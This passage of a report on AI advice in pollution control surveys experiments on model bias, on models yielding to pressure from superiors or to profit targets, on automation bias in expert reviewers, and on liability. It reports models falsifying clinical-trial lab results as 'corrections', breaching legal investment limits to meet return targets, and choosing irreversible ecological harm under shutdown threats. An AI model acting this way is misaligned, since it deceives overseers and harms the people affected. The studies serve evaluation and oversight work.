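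Inspection rankings are much harder to challenge. Courts usually leave agencies free to decide whom to inspect, and a penalized company can dispute the violation itself regardless of how EPA chose the site. People living near a site that the model ranks too low have no penalty to appeal and may never learn of the ranking. For them, the withheld impact assessment may be the main check on the only high-impact tool EPA uses.

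## Experiments on the slant of environmental advice and on models under pressure

Advice can mislead even when all its facts are right. It may favour one kind of policy regardless of who asks, or it may tell the person asking what they want to hear. Both faults matter most where the rules leave room for judgement, such as in deciding whether a small breach deserves a penalty. The accuracy scores in the earlier cases would not reveal either fault.

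### Greener than the average German

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 statements from a German environmental survey to 31 models in June 2026. Seven statements measure feelings, such as worry about the environment left to future generations. The other ten measure opinions, such as whether the economy should grow even if this harms the environment. Each model receives a score from 0 to 10 on each scale, based on its answers.

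On both scales, 19 models scored above the average for the 2,552 people surveyed in 2024, and only four scored below it. The difference is modest, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the public's average. The researchers found no systematic link between the scores and a model's size or country of origin, so an agency cannot predict a model's slant from where its developer is based.

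The models' answers looked less green on questions about money. Most gave a figure between 50 and 200 euros when asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. The German Environment Agency, which employs two of the researchers, estimates the climate damage at 300 euros per tonne. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into the models' valuations, because some changed by orders of magnitude when a question mentioned trillions instead of billions.

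### A preference for modest remedies

An earlier study, by Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, looked at how chatbots explain environmental problems in their own words. According to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, the team wrote 14 prompts about how such problems are defined, the evidence for them, and their causes, consequences and solutions. Three researchers separately put the prompts to four chatbots. EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the answers on nine environmental issues consistently proposed incremental remedies, stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors.

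The two studies used different standards, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Kunkel and colleagues compared models with the German public, while van der Ven's team judged chatbots against what it believes the problems require. A chatbot can therefore be greener than the average citizen and still too cautious for van der Ven's team. In his article, reposted on johansen.se as *AI is bad for the environment* (2025), van der Ven calls the chatbots' solutions "drastically out of sync" with the time available.

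One statement in the German survey is that only a fundamental change to the economy and our way of life can solve environmental problems. A model that agreed with it and then proposed small policy changes would be inconsistent. The published scores average this statement with nine others, so they do not show how often models did this. The chatbots in van der Ven's study date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer models may answer differently.

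A preference for modest remedies does little harm when an operator wants to know what to adjust tomorrow. It could do more harm at IJmuiden, where Tata Steel has told the province that only closing the coke plants would end the breaches. An advice system that kept suggesting better door seals and more frequent inspections would give sound technical advice but leave out the main decision, which is whether to close the plants. A green slant can also do harm, for example if a consultant's system recommends expensive equipment that the permit does not require.

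### Why survey answers are a poor guide to advice for a plant

The German survey is about private life. Its behaviour questions cover shower heads, flights and meat, and the models had to answer with a single number and no explanation. Models with higher opinion scores tended to recommend habits that save more carbon dioxide, so the survey is somewhat useful for predicting advice to households. But it includes none of the permits, budgets or doubtful sensor readings that come with an operator's question.

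Questions about companies are closer to the subject, but the answers are hard to reconcile. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) asked five models to rate statements from 1 to 9. LLaMA gave the maximum 9 to the long-term importance of ethics and social responsibility, but it also gave 7.4 to the statement that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy. Claude gave that statement 1.8 and GPT 2.7.

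A more direct test compares a model's statements with its choices. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models business decisions in which one option would cause irreversible ecological harm for a near-term gain. They also asked 21 deployed models to rate their concern for people and the environment. Only 11 gave a usable rating, and six of those rated their concern well above what their choices suggested. Eleven models are too few for a firm estimate, but the gap is a good reason not to choose an advice system by its questionnaire answers.

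### When the person asking disagrees

Kunkel and colleagues also tested whether the survey answers changed with the person asking. They added an introduction such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation" and measured how far the two scores moved:

shift = √(change in feeling score² + change in opinion score²)

If the first score fell by 1.5 points and the second by 1.2, the shift would be 1.9. The average shift across six professional roles was 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2. These figures may exaggerate the models' tendency to please the user, because many of the statements are in the first person. A model given "I am the CFO" followed by "It worries me" may reasonably answer as the CFO would be likely to.

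Wang (2026) avoids this problem in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* by giving the models evidence that supports one answer. In this experiment from November 2026, nine models estimated account balances for an auditor. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client explained the gap with two payment plans worth $550,000 each but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

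After each estimate, the model received a message from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank or the client's chief financial officer. The sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but gave no new evidence. As a control, the model was only asked to confirm or revise its figure. The nine models produced 6,480 replies from six cases, eight runs of each case and 15 messages. Wang analysed the replies that followed a correct first estimate.

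The table shows how often the models moved their estimate in the requested direction. For the control message, it shows how often the estimate moved in that direction anyway.

| Sender | Six GPT-6 and Claude models: lower | Higher | Gemma 4 31B: lower | Higher | Qwen3.8 27B: lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 2% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Colleague | 1% | 19% | 11% | 100% | 35% | 50% |
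| Client | 0% | 4% | 0% | 92% | 2% | 4% |
| Control message | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model yielded significantly when the client wanted a lower figure, which would have made the client's profits look better. The GPT-6 and Claude models that did yield mostly moved towards a higher, more cautious figure when people inside the audit firm wanted one. Of these models, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate in 2% of trials when the partner wanted a higher figure, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 50%. The ninth model, Granite 4.2 30B, showed no significant effect, but it had only 16 usable first estimates.

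This is encouraging for a regulator whose system receives objections from a company, but less so for a plant's own system. The experiment separated the boss from the interested party, and at a plant they are often the same person. A manager who wants a lower estimate of a gas leak has both the client's motive and the partner's authority. Gemma and Qwen lowered their estimates for the partner in nearly every trial. A plant or agency that picks a small model like these to keep its files confidential should test how it responds to a superior.

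Wang also added a hint of personal gain to some messages. The partner mentioned the coming promotion round, or the client mentioned a job opening. The models yielded in 52 of 1,484 trials when the message contained such a hint, compared with 194 when it contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. After the client's hint, the models referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials. After the partner's hint, the three GPT-6 models did so in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

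Auditing has clear written rules about unsupported claims and job offers from clients, which may explain why the models resisted the client so well. Advice on an odour or an ageing filter has fewer such rules. The messages were also mild and were sent only once, whereas a determined manager could keep asking.

### When the model has a target

A company can also influence the advice without arguing, by putting a business goal in the system's standing instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this on eight models in 3,600 trials. In each trial, a model reviewed one of three documents from a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, near-accidents were about five to seven times as frequent on the night shift as on the other shifts, but the safety manager attributed this to better reporting. Some models also had an instruction to maximise profit. This instruction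 warned them against both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones.

With the profit instruction, the share of answers that accepted the reassuring explanation rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The effect exceeded 15 percentage points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini but was close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. All of these models are now old. When a danger was unmistakable, every model escalated it regardless of its instructions.

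In a follow-up with four models, goals of efficiency and growth each raised the share of reassuring answers by 9.7 points. A goal of profit and safety together raised it by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance, and a goal of safety alone had no effect. In So's view, this asymmetry points to a fault in the models rather than simple obedience. But the models may already have given safety priority, since the company policies in every prompt included an instruction to escalate safety trends. Either way, a plant that tells its system to "cut energy costs safely" should not assume that "safely" cancels the effect of "cut energy costs".

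A target can also lead a model to break a rule that it refuses to break on request. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 financial decisions in November 2026. In one set, an investment agent had a legal limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When the user asked it to exceed the limit, all eight models refused every time. When the user gave it only a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of cases, and two others did so in more than 30%.

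The same thing could happen with the ammonium limit of 5 mg/L. A system might refuse to help an operator exceed the limit but, when asked to cut power use by 10%, recommend an oxygen set-point that pushes ammonium above it. The result for holding limits was unusual, though, because across all 828 decisions six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to. A test therefore needs to include both direct requests to break a limit and requests, such as cutting power use, that could lead a system to break it.

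Agents that can change files pose a further risk. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which an agent could reach its target only by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and presented the changes as corrections of data errors. Misconduct rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. From older to newer versions, the rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four, including from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. LLM judges did all the scoring. A plant can keep its advice system from falsifying monitoring records by giving it read-only access to them.

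Northen and Wang's decisions are the closest to environmental work. They raised the pressure in six steps, from a neutral request to a single business target, a threat to shut the model down and finally an extreme demand. At each level, the model faced 22 decisions with an irreversible option. An untrained version of Qwen3-30B, meaning one without the researchers' extra training, chose the harmful option in 0%, 0%, 9%, 14%, 64% and 77% of them. The researchers summarise such a series as one number, giving the first and last levels half weight:

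(0/2 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.64 + 0.77/2) / 5 = 0.25

On this scale, the 21 deployed models ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. Free-text answers in a companion paper, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), show how such a choice can come about. When asked whether to finance a trawler for a deep-sea bank, the model recognised that the description strongly suggested coral or sponges, but it approved the loan because its "sole metric" was the volume of financing.

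Extra training on documents about human and environmental welfare cut the share of harmful choices under the highest pressure from 77% to between 5% and 32%. But the researchers ran each test only once, and a change of software alone moved the score of the model without the extra training from 0.25 to 0.20. They keep the scenarios secret to stop developers training on them, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic the scenarios are.

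Instructions can also push models towards greener choices. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 scenarios, polluting had the highest payoff. Models given descriptions of their characters almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they were shown the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases. A regulator who used such a simulation to predict how companies would react to a new rule could get a far too optimistic prediction.

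### One odour complaint, two people asking

Suppose a resident who lives 600 metres from a wastewater plant reports a smell of rotten eggs at nine in the evening. The wind was blowing from the plant to the house. A hydrogen sulphide monitor at the fence read four times its usual level, and the maintenance log shows that a sludge tank was uncovered for two hours. The permit requires covers to stay closed except during maintenance. A farm in the same direction had spread slurry that afternoon, and nobody took a measurement at the house.

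In a consistency test, researchers would give the advice system this same file each time and ask whether the plant probably caused the smell and what should happen next. One version of the question would begin "I manage the plant" and another "I live near the plant". A third would have no introduction, to show which introduction changed the answer.

| Part of the answer | Should it match? | Warning sign |
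|---|---|---|
| Likely source | Yes | The manager's answer blames the farm and the resident's blames the plant |
| Permit condition | Yes | Only the resident's answer mentions the rule on covers |
| Missing evidence | Yes | Only the manager's answer points out that nobody measured at the house |
| Need for an investigation | Yes | The system recommends one only to the resident |
| Next step for the person asking | No | None: the manager can check the cover, and the resident can call the regulator |

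Each answer in the table could be accurate on its own. A reader would notice the fault only by comparing the two, which neither the manager nor the resident is likely to do.

One run of each version is not enough, because models can give different answers to the same question. In Jurkevicius and Hsu's tests, the monthly recommendations changed between some repeats even though the evidence was the same. Suppose the system names the plant as the likely source in 3 of 5 runs for the manager and 5 of 5 for the resident. A gap that large would arise by chance 44% of the time. With 11 of 20 and 18 of 20, the gap would be slightly smaller, but one at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

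The testers could then use Wang's method and reply to each answer with an objection but no evidence. The manager would say the finding is too harsh and the resident would say it is too lenient, and neither objection should change the finding. The testers could repeat the test with "keep complaints low" in the system's instructions to see whether a target has the same effect as a person's objection.

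A system that blamed the plant for every smell would pass all of these checks. The testers should therefore also change the facts, for example by reversing the wind direction and closing the tank, and confirm that the answer changes for both people. They should give both people the same documents, although in real use the manager's system can probably read the maintenance log, while the resident may have only a general chatbot and a description of the smell.

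## Experiments on whether expert reviewers catch errors in AI advice

South Carolina's permit staff correct every AI draft, EPA requires a person to verify every AI-generated conclusion, and the paper on the Chinese enforcement benchmark calls for officers to review every output. All three approaches rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers in other fields have given people advice that was sometimes wrong and tested how often they noticed.

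The main obstacle to catching errors is automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear regulation, describes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as an ammonium limit that tightens in winter, because the software did not mention it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by lowering the oxygen set-point while ammonium is already rising.

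### A wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood

The experiment closest to plant work is in a Polytechnique Montréal doctoral thesis, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025). Twenty chemical engineering students ran a simulated chemical plant in which a fault set off 15 or 27 alarms within minutes, known as an alarm flood. A diagnostic tool then named the likely cause, gave a confidence percentage and could highlight the alarms behind its diagnosis. The students thought the tool was an AI system, but a researcher was operating it.

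Each student handled two faults, one with a correct diagnosis from the tool and one with a wrong diagnosis. The alarms and readings were enough to find the true cause, and the students knew that the tool could make mistakes. With a wrong diagnosis, the average time from the first alarm to the student's response rose from 64 to 141 seconds for one fault and from 68 to 174 seconds for the other. The students also reported less trust in the tool, yet Ung concludes that 85% of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

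That figure probably overstates the students' deference. Combined with the odds ratio of 6.93 that Ung reports, it implies that 11 of the 20 students took the right action after a correct diagnosis and 3 of the 20 after a wrong one. Because nine students failed even with good advice, some of the 17 failures with bad advice may have had causes other than deference. The fall from 55% to 15% is still large.

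The students' behaviour fits an older finding from aviation. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Warnings that the software can be wrong, such as the on-screen notices in China's guidelines, may therefore change what people say more than what they do.

Experienced operators would probably do better than students using a simulator for the first time. The result also applies more to emergencies than to routine advice. An operator considering a lower oxygen set-point has time to check the sensor, but one facing dozens of alarms after a blower fails may not.

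Accurate advice can help in a control room. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had software that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. In two simpler faults, this group recovered faster than a group that had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but not the software. In an alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the group with the software acknowledged more alarms. An earlier experiment in Ung's thesis had a more favourable result. An accurate tool helped most when the alarms did not point clearly to the cause.

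### Physicians who could see the sources

Permit writers have more time than control-room operators and can often look up the documents that a draft cites. The best evidence on this kind of review comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system that ran on the 2025 model Llama-4 Scout, and judged whether each source supported the answer. They could then keep or change their own answer.

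Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the counts in the paper to separate the cases where CORA was right from those where it was wrong.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing the advice | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The physicians gained far more from CORA's good advice than they lost from its bad advice. But when CORA was wrong, they reached the right answer only about a third of the time and would have done better without it.

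Physicians gave up correct answers much more often when CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would have affected both the ratings of the sources and the final decisions.

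The IJmuiden reports that cited the other coke plant's rules could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The reviewer would find the number in the cited condition, which may make the error more convincing.

### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training enables physicians to catch errors in AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

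The group with the planted errors scored 73.3% and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points. Part of this loss may have occurred because physicians lacked good advice, rather than because bad advice misled them, since every physician in the comparison group had error-free advice.

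Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

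Other experiments found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI's advice was right, so 7% is not the chance of accepting wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

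The difficulty of checking may explain some of the variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. A pathologist can check the output by looking at the tissue again. A permit writer can easily check the arithmetic behind a limit, but may need records that are not in the file to find out whether the river's flow has changed. A reviewer could therefore catch nearly all errors of one kind but hardly any of another.

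### How many errors get through

If a share e of the drafts is wrong and reviewers catch and correct a share c of those errors, then

errors that get through = number of drafts × e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts. The third row uses the dermatologists' results for comparison, although permit writers may do better or worse.

| Drafts with an error (e) | Errors caught (c) | Wrong drafts | Errors that get through |
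|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 5% | 34% | 50 | 33 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 10 | 5 |

An agency cannot predict the number of bad permits from the software's error rate alone, because the number also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If the software makes errors in 5% of 1,000 permits, 5 bad permits will be issued if reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and 25 if they catch 50%. A better model does not guarantee better permits, because reviewers may check its work less carefully. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1% but reviewers then catch 50% of errors instead of 90%, the agency will still issue 5 bad permits.

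Reviewers may well relax when errors are rare. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95% accurate may do the most damage once its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. In most of the experiments with deliberate errors, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases. But a permit writer whose software makes one error in a hundred drafts could go for months without seeing one, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory.

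Time pressure can also lower the catch rate, since a reviewer with ten minutes will open fewer documents than one with an hour. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. An agency should therefore record how serious the missed errors are. In the river example, where the correct limit is 3.2 mg/L, a limit of 3.4 is much less harmful than one of 5.0.

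The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 950 correct drafts, they introduce nine or ten new errors, about twice as many as they would miss if they caught 90% of the existing errors.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve or can override an automated system's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look legitimate and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the staff who operate them. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works,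 and let the public review both before adopting the system.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls the human in the loop "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". Dooling accepts that AI has many good uses in government, but argues that it cannot make policy decisions that depend on values. For significant regulations, Dooling objects to officials signing off on work produced by an outside party or an AI system, and says officials should do the reasoning and use algorithms to help.

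The case for review is that people often make better decisions with AI than without it, as the dermatologists did. Evidence from ordinary work is also less worrying than some of the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. It found no detectable difference, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

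But reviewers can do better with the software than without it and still be less accurate than the software alone. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians who reviewed its answers in 82.6%, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate on these questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two other trials in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

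The dermatology study is a poor argument for removing reviewers from pollution control, because its questions came from benchmarks, each with one best answer and all the necessary facts in the question. Reviewers in pollution control can obtain facts that the software lacks. For example, an operator can put a clean oxygen meter in the tank, and a permit writer can phone the plant. Reviewers who only reread the draft lose much of that advantage.

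In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) therefore argue that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do before requiring human involvement. Correcting errors takes time, evidence and expertise, while explaining a decision to residents requires an understanding of the reasons for it, which may call for different training.

An agency could reconcile Green's objection with the case for review by measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch and using the software only where that share is high enough. Dooling's objection would remain even if reviewers caught every factual error. It is weak for renewing a minor permit with a calculated limit, but much stronger for a decision such as whether to close the IJmuiden coke plants, which means weighing jobs against residents' health.

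### Ways to catch more errors

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial assessment before seeing any AI conclusion that is significant for safety. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* supports this. In its online experiments, laypeople given wrong AI advice about defendants were less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgement. But the dermatologists all judged first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA disagreed with them and was wrong.

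Having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's should work better for a permit limit than for a diagnosis, because a difference between two numbers needs explaining. A permit writer who has calculated 3.2 mg/L and then sees 5.0 mg/L in the draft can compare the river flows used in the two calculations. The agency could require permit writers to give a written reason before replacing their own figure with the draft's.

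The dermatology results suggest that sources help reviewers reject an answer when they can see that the source doesn't match it. The software should therefore show the plant, outfall and date each source passage covers next to those given in the draft. An explanation of the model's reasoning is a weaker safeguard. Stein cites a study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, which was not a significant improvement. Accurate advice raised accuracy by only 2.9 to 4.4 points.

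**Planting known errors.** An agency can insert errors into some drafts and count how many its reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planting errors is the most direct way to measure c, and it may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a limit from the wrong outfall, and someone must remove them before the agency issues the permit.

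A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they find 18 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If they find 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82–95%.

**Limiting the caseload.** Suppose an agency has 250 hours to review 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error. At 15 minutes per draft, its reviewers catch half of the errors, or 25. At 45 minutes per draft, they would catch 90% of the errors in the drafts they review, but they would have time for only a third of the drafts. If the errors are spread evenly, they would catch 15. The slower review catches more errors than the faster one only if the agency can select a third of the drafts that includes at least 28 of the 50 with errors. Otherwise, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer drafts. Spending 45 minutes on every draft would take 750 hours.

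In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says that an operator who cannot explain what the software is doing is "obligated to turn it off". Veolia's plant managers had similar authority over the aeration software and often used that authority. A permit writer needs the same freedom to reject a draft and start again, even if that means missing a deadline.

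Personal responsibility, apart from any legal duty, also seems to help reviewers catch errors. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in recruitment, cites flight-simulator experiments in which people who were responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less of the bias, but crews were as prone to it as individuals. Requiring a second signature may therefore achieve little if each reviewer assumes the other has checked. But naming one person responsible is unfair, and probably ineffective, if that person has neither the time to check nor the authority to reject the advice.

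Planting errors and judging first work well together. The agency could use planted errors to learn which kinds reviewers miss, then require independent calculations for those. Stein also suggests tracking how often reviewers change the AI's output. A fall in that rate, like the acceptance rates at the Pima County plant, could have a good or a bad cause, and a test with planted errors can show which.

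### Losing the skill to review

Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability that people no longer practise. A permit writer learns where mistakes tend to occur in old files by working through them, and may lose that knowledge after several years of approving drafts. Newer staff may never acquire it. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled, so an agency's reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as its experts retire, even if the software stays the same. If that share fell from 90% to 70%, three times as many errors would get through.

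Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. The evidence of lost skill at Veolia's French plants was weak.

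In preliminary interviews for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most physicians did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, though deskilling came up as a risk. People may be poor judges of their own decline, since they have few chances to notice that a skill they rarely use is fading.

Stein recommends that staff regularly do some reviews without AI. In South Carolina, drafting a permit by hand took roughly 90 hours, compared with 7.5 hours with the AI tools. If staff drafted one permit in ten by hand, the average would rise to about 16 hours, about twice the time with AI alone but still less than a fifth of the original time. The agency could also run the software on the same applications and compare its drafts with the staff's to help estimate how often the software is wrong.

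## Who is liable when a plant follows wrong advice

When a reviewer misses an error, someone has to take responsibility for the result. Suppose the operator in the ammonium example accepts the advice to lower the oxygen set-point from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L. But the oxygen sensor is fouled and reads 1 mg/L too high, so the tank holds only 0.2 mg/L of oxygen. The discharge contains 7 mg/L of ammonium for three days, above the daily maximum of 5 mg/L, and fish die downstream.

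A public authority may seek a penalty, a neighbour may seek compensation, and the plant may try to recover money from whoever supplied the advice. Each claim requires different proof. Courts have hardly begun to deal with AI advice of this kind, so most answers come from applying general legal rules to new facts.

### The permit holder

Permit holders are strictly liable under the US Clean Water Act, so EPA or the state does not have to show that anyone was careless or meant to exceed the limit. Under section 122.41 of the federal rules (eCFR), any breach of a discharge permit violates the Act. If a permit sets a limit of 5 mg/L, the agency must prove only that the permit set that limit and that the plant discharged more. The plant's own monitoring reports usually prove both.

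For three days, the maximum civil penalty in court is 3 × $68,445, or $205,335. EPA can also impose a smaller penalty itself, of up to $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total, according to current eCFR figures. If the permit set only a monthly average, three days at 7 mg/L and 27 days at 3.5 would average 3.85, which would not be a breach. If the average did exceed the limit, the maximum could rise to about $2.1 million, because several US courts have treated a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of the month.

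Penalties are usually much lower than the maximum. Courts consider how serious the breach was, what the plant gained from it, the plant's record and its efforts to comply. Evidence that the plant had tested the advice system and maintained its sensors could therefore reduce the penalty, but the plant would still be liable.

The plant might try the "upset" defence, which covers exceptional incidents beyond its reasonable control. It would have to prove the cause from operating logs made at the time, show that it was being run properly, and have notified the authority within 24 hours. The defence excludes operational error and lack of preventive maintenance, so a fouled sensor would probably defeat it. It also applies only to limits based on what treatment technology can achieve, not to limits calculated from the condition of the river, as in the permit-drafting example. A state can also leave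 the defence out of its permits, according to the federal rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Requirements for permitting*.

The permit requires the plant to operate its equipment properly, which includes quality assurance, so neglecting the sensor could itself be a violation. The plant must also give advance notice of planned changes that may lead to a breach. If the system's advice included a warning that ammonium might exceed the limit and the operator went ahead anyway, the saved conversation could be evidence against the plant.

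### Penalties and compensation under EU law

In the EU, member states set the penalties, but the revised Industrial Emissions Directive limits how lenient they can be. Article 79 requires fines that take away whatever the company gained from the breach. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine must be at least 3% of the operator's annual turnover in the EU. A company with an EU turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined €6 million or more. Three days of excess ammonium, however, might well not count as one of the most serious breaches.

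Article 79a gives people a right to compensation if a breach damages their health. Linklaters' *Revised Industrial Emissions Directive published in the Official Journal* describes this as the first such right in EU environmental legislation. The European Commission proposed reversing the burden of proof, but the final text does not reverse it. A resident therefore generally has to prove the breach, the illness and the link between them, although national rules must not make this excessively difficult. The time limit for a claim cannot start until the breach has ended and the resident knows, or should know, about the damage.

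Member states had to put these rules into national law by 1 July 2026. The rules help people near a coke plant more than people near the ammonium discharge, because 7 mg/L of ammonium is much more dangerous to fish than to people. The directive's category for waste treatment also excludes activities covered by the EU's law on urban wastewater, so it would not normally cover an ordinary municipal sewage works.

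### The operator

In the United States, the operator could face criminal charges as well as discipline at work. The Clean Water Act's penalties apply to "any person" who violates a permit condition, and that can include an employee or a contractor. The rules on eCFR list up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation and up to three years for a knowing one.

Negligence here can mean ordinary carelessness. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor who was off duty when a contractor's digger hit an oil pipeline. A prosecutor in the ammonium case would have to show that a reasonable operator would have checked the sensor or reacted to the rising ammonium, and that this would have prevented the breach. A maintenance log showing that the sensor was overdue for cleaning would help the prosecution.

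The operator can reply that the sensor had passed its scheduled check and that the ammonium was normal when the set-point changed. A prosecution for one honest mistake is unlikely. Prosecution becomes more likely if the operator sees a laboratory result of 7 mg/L and leaves the set-point alone, because the breach may then be a knowing one. Tampering with a required monitoring device to hide the problem carries up to two years in prison, twice the maximum for a negligent breach.

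### The signing engineer

An operator can usually change a set-point without an engineer's signature, but an engineer may have signed the operating manual or the study that allowed values as low as 1.2 mg/L. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals such a document must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work, with no provision for software to take the engineer's place.

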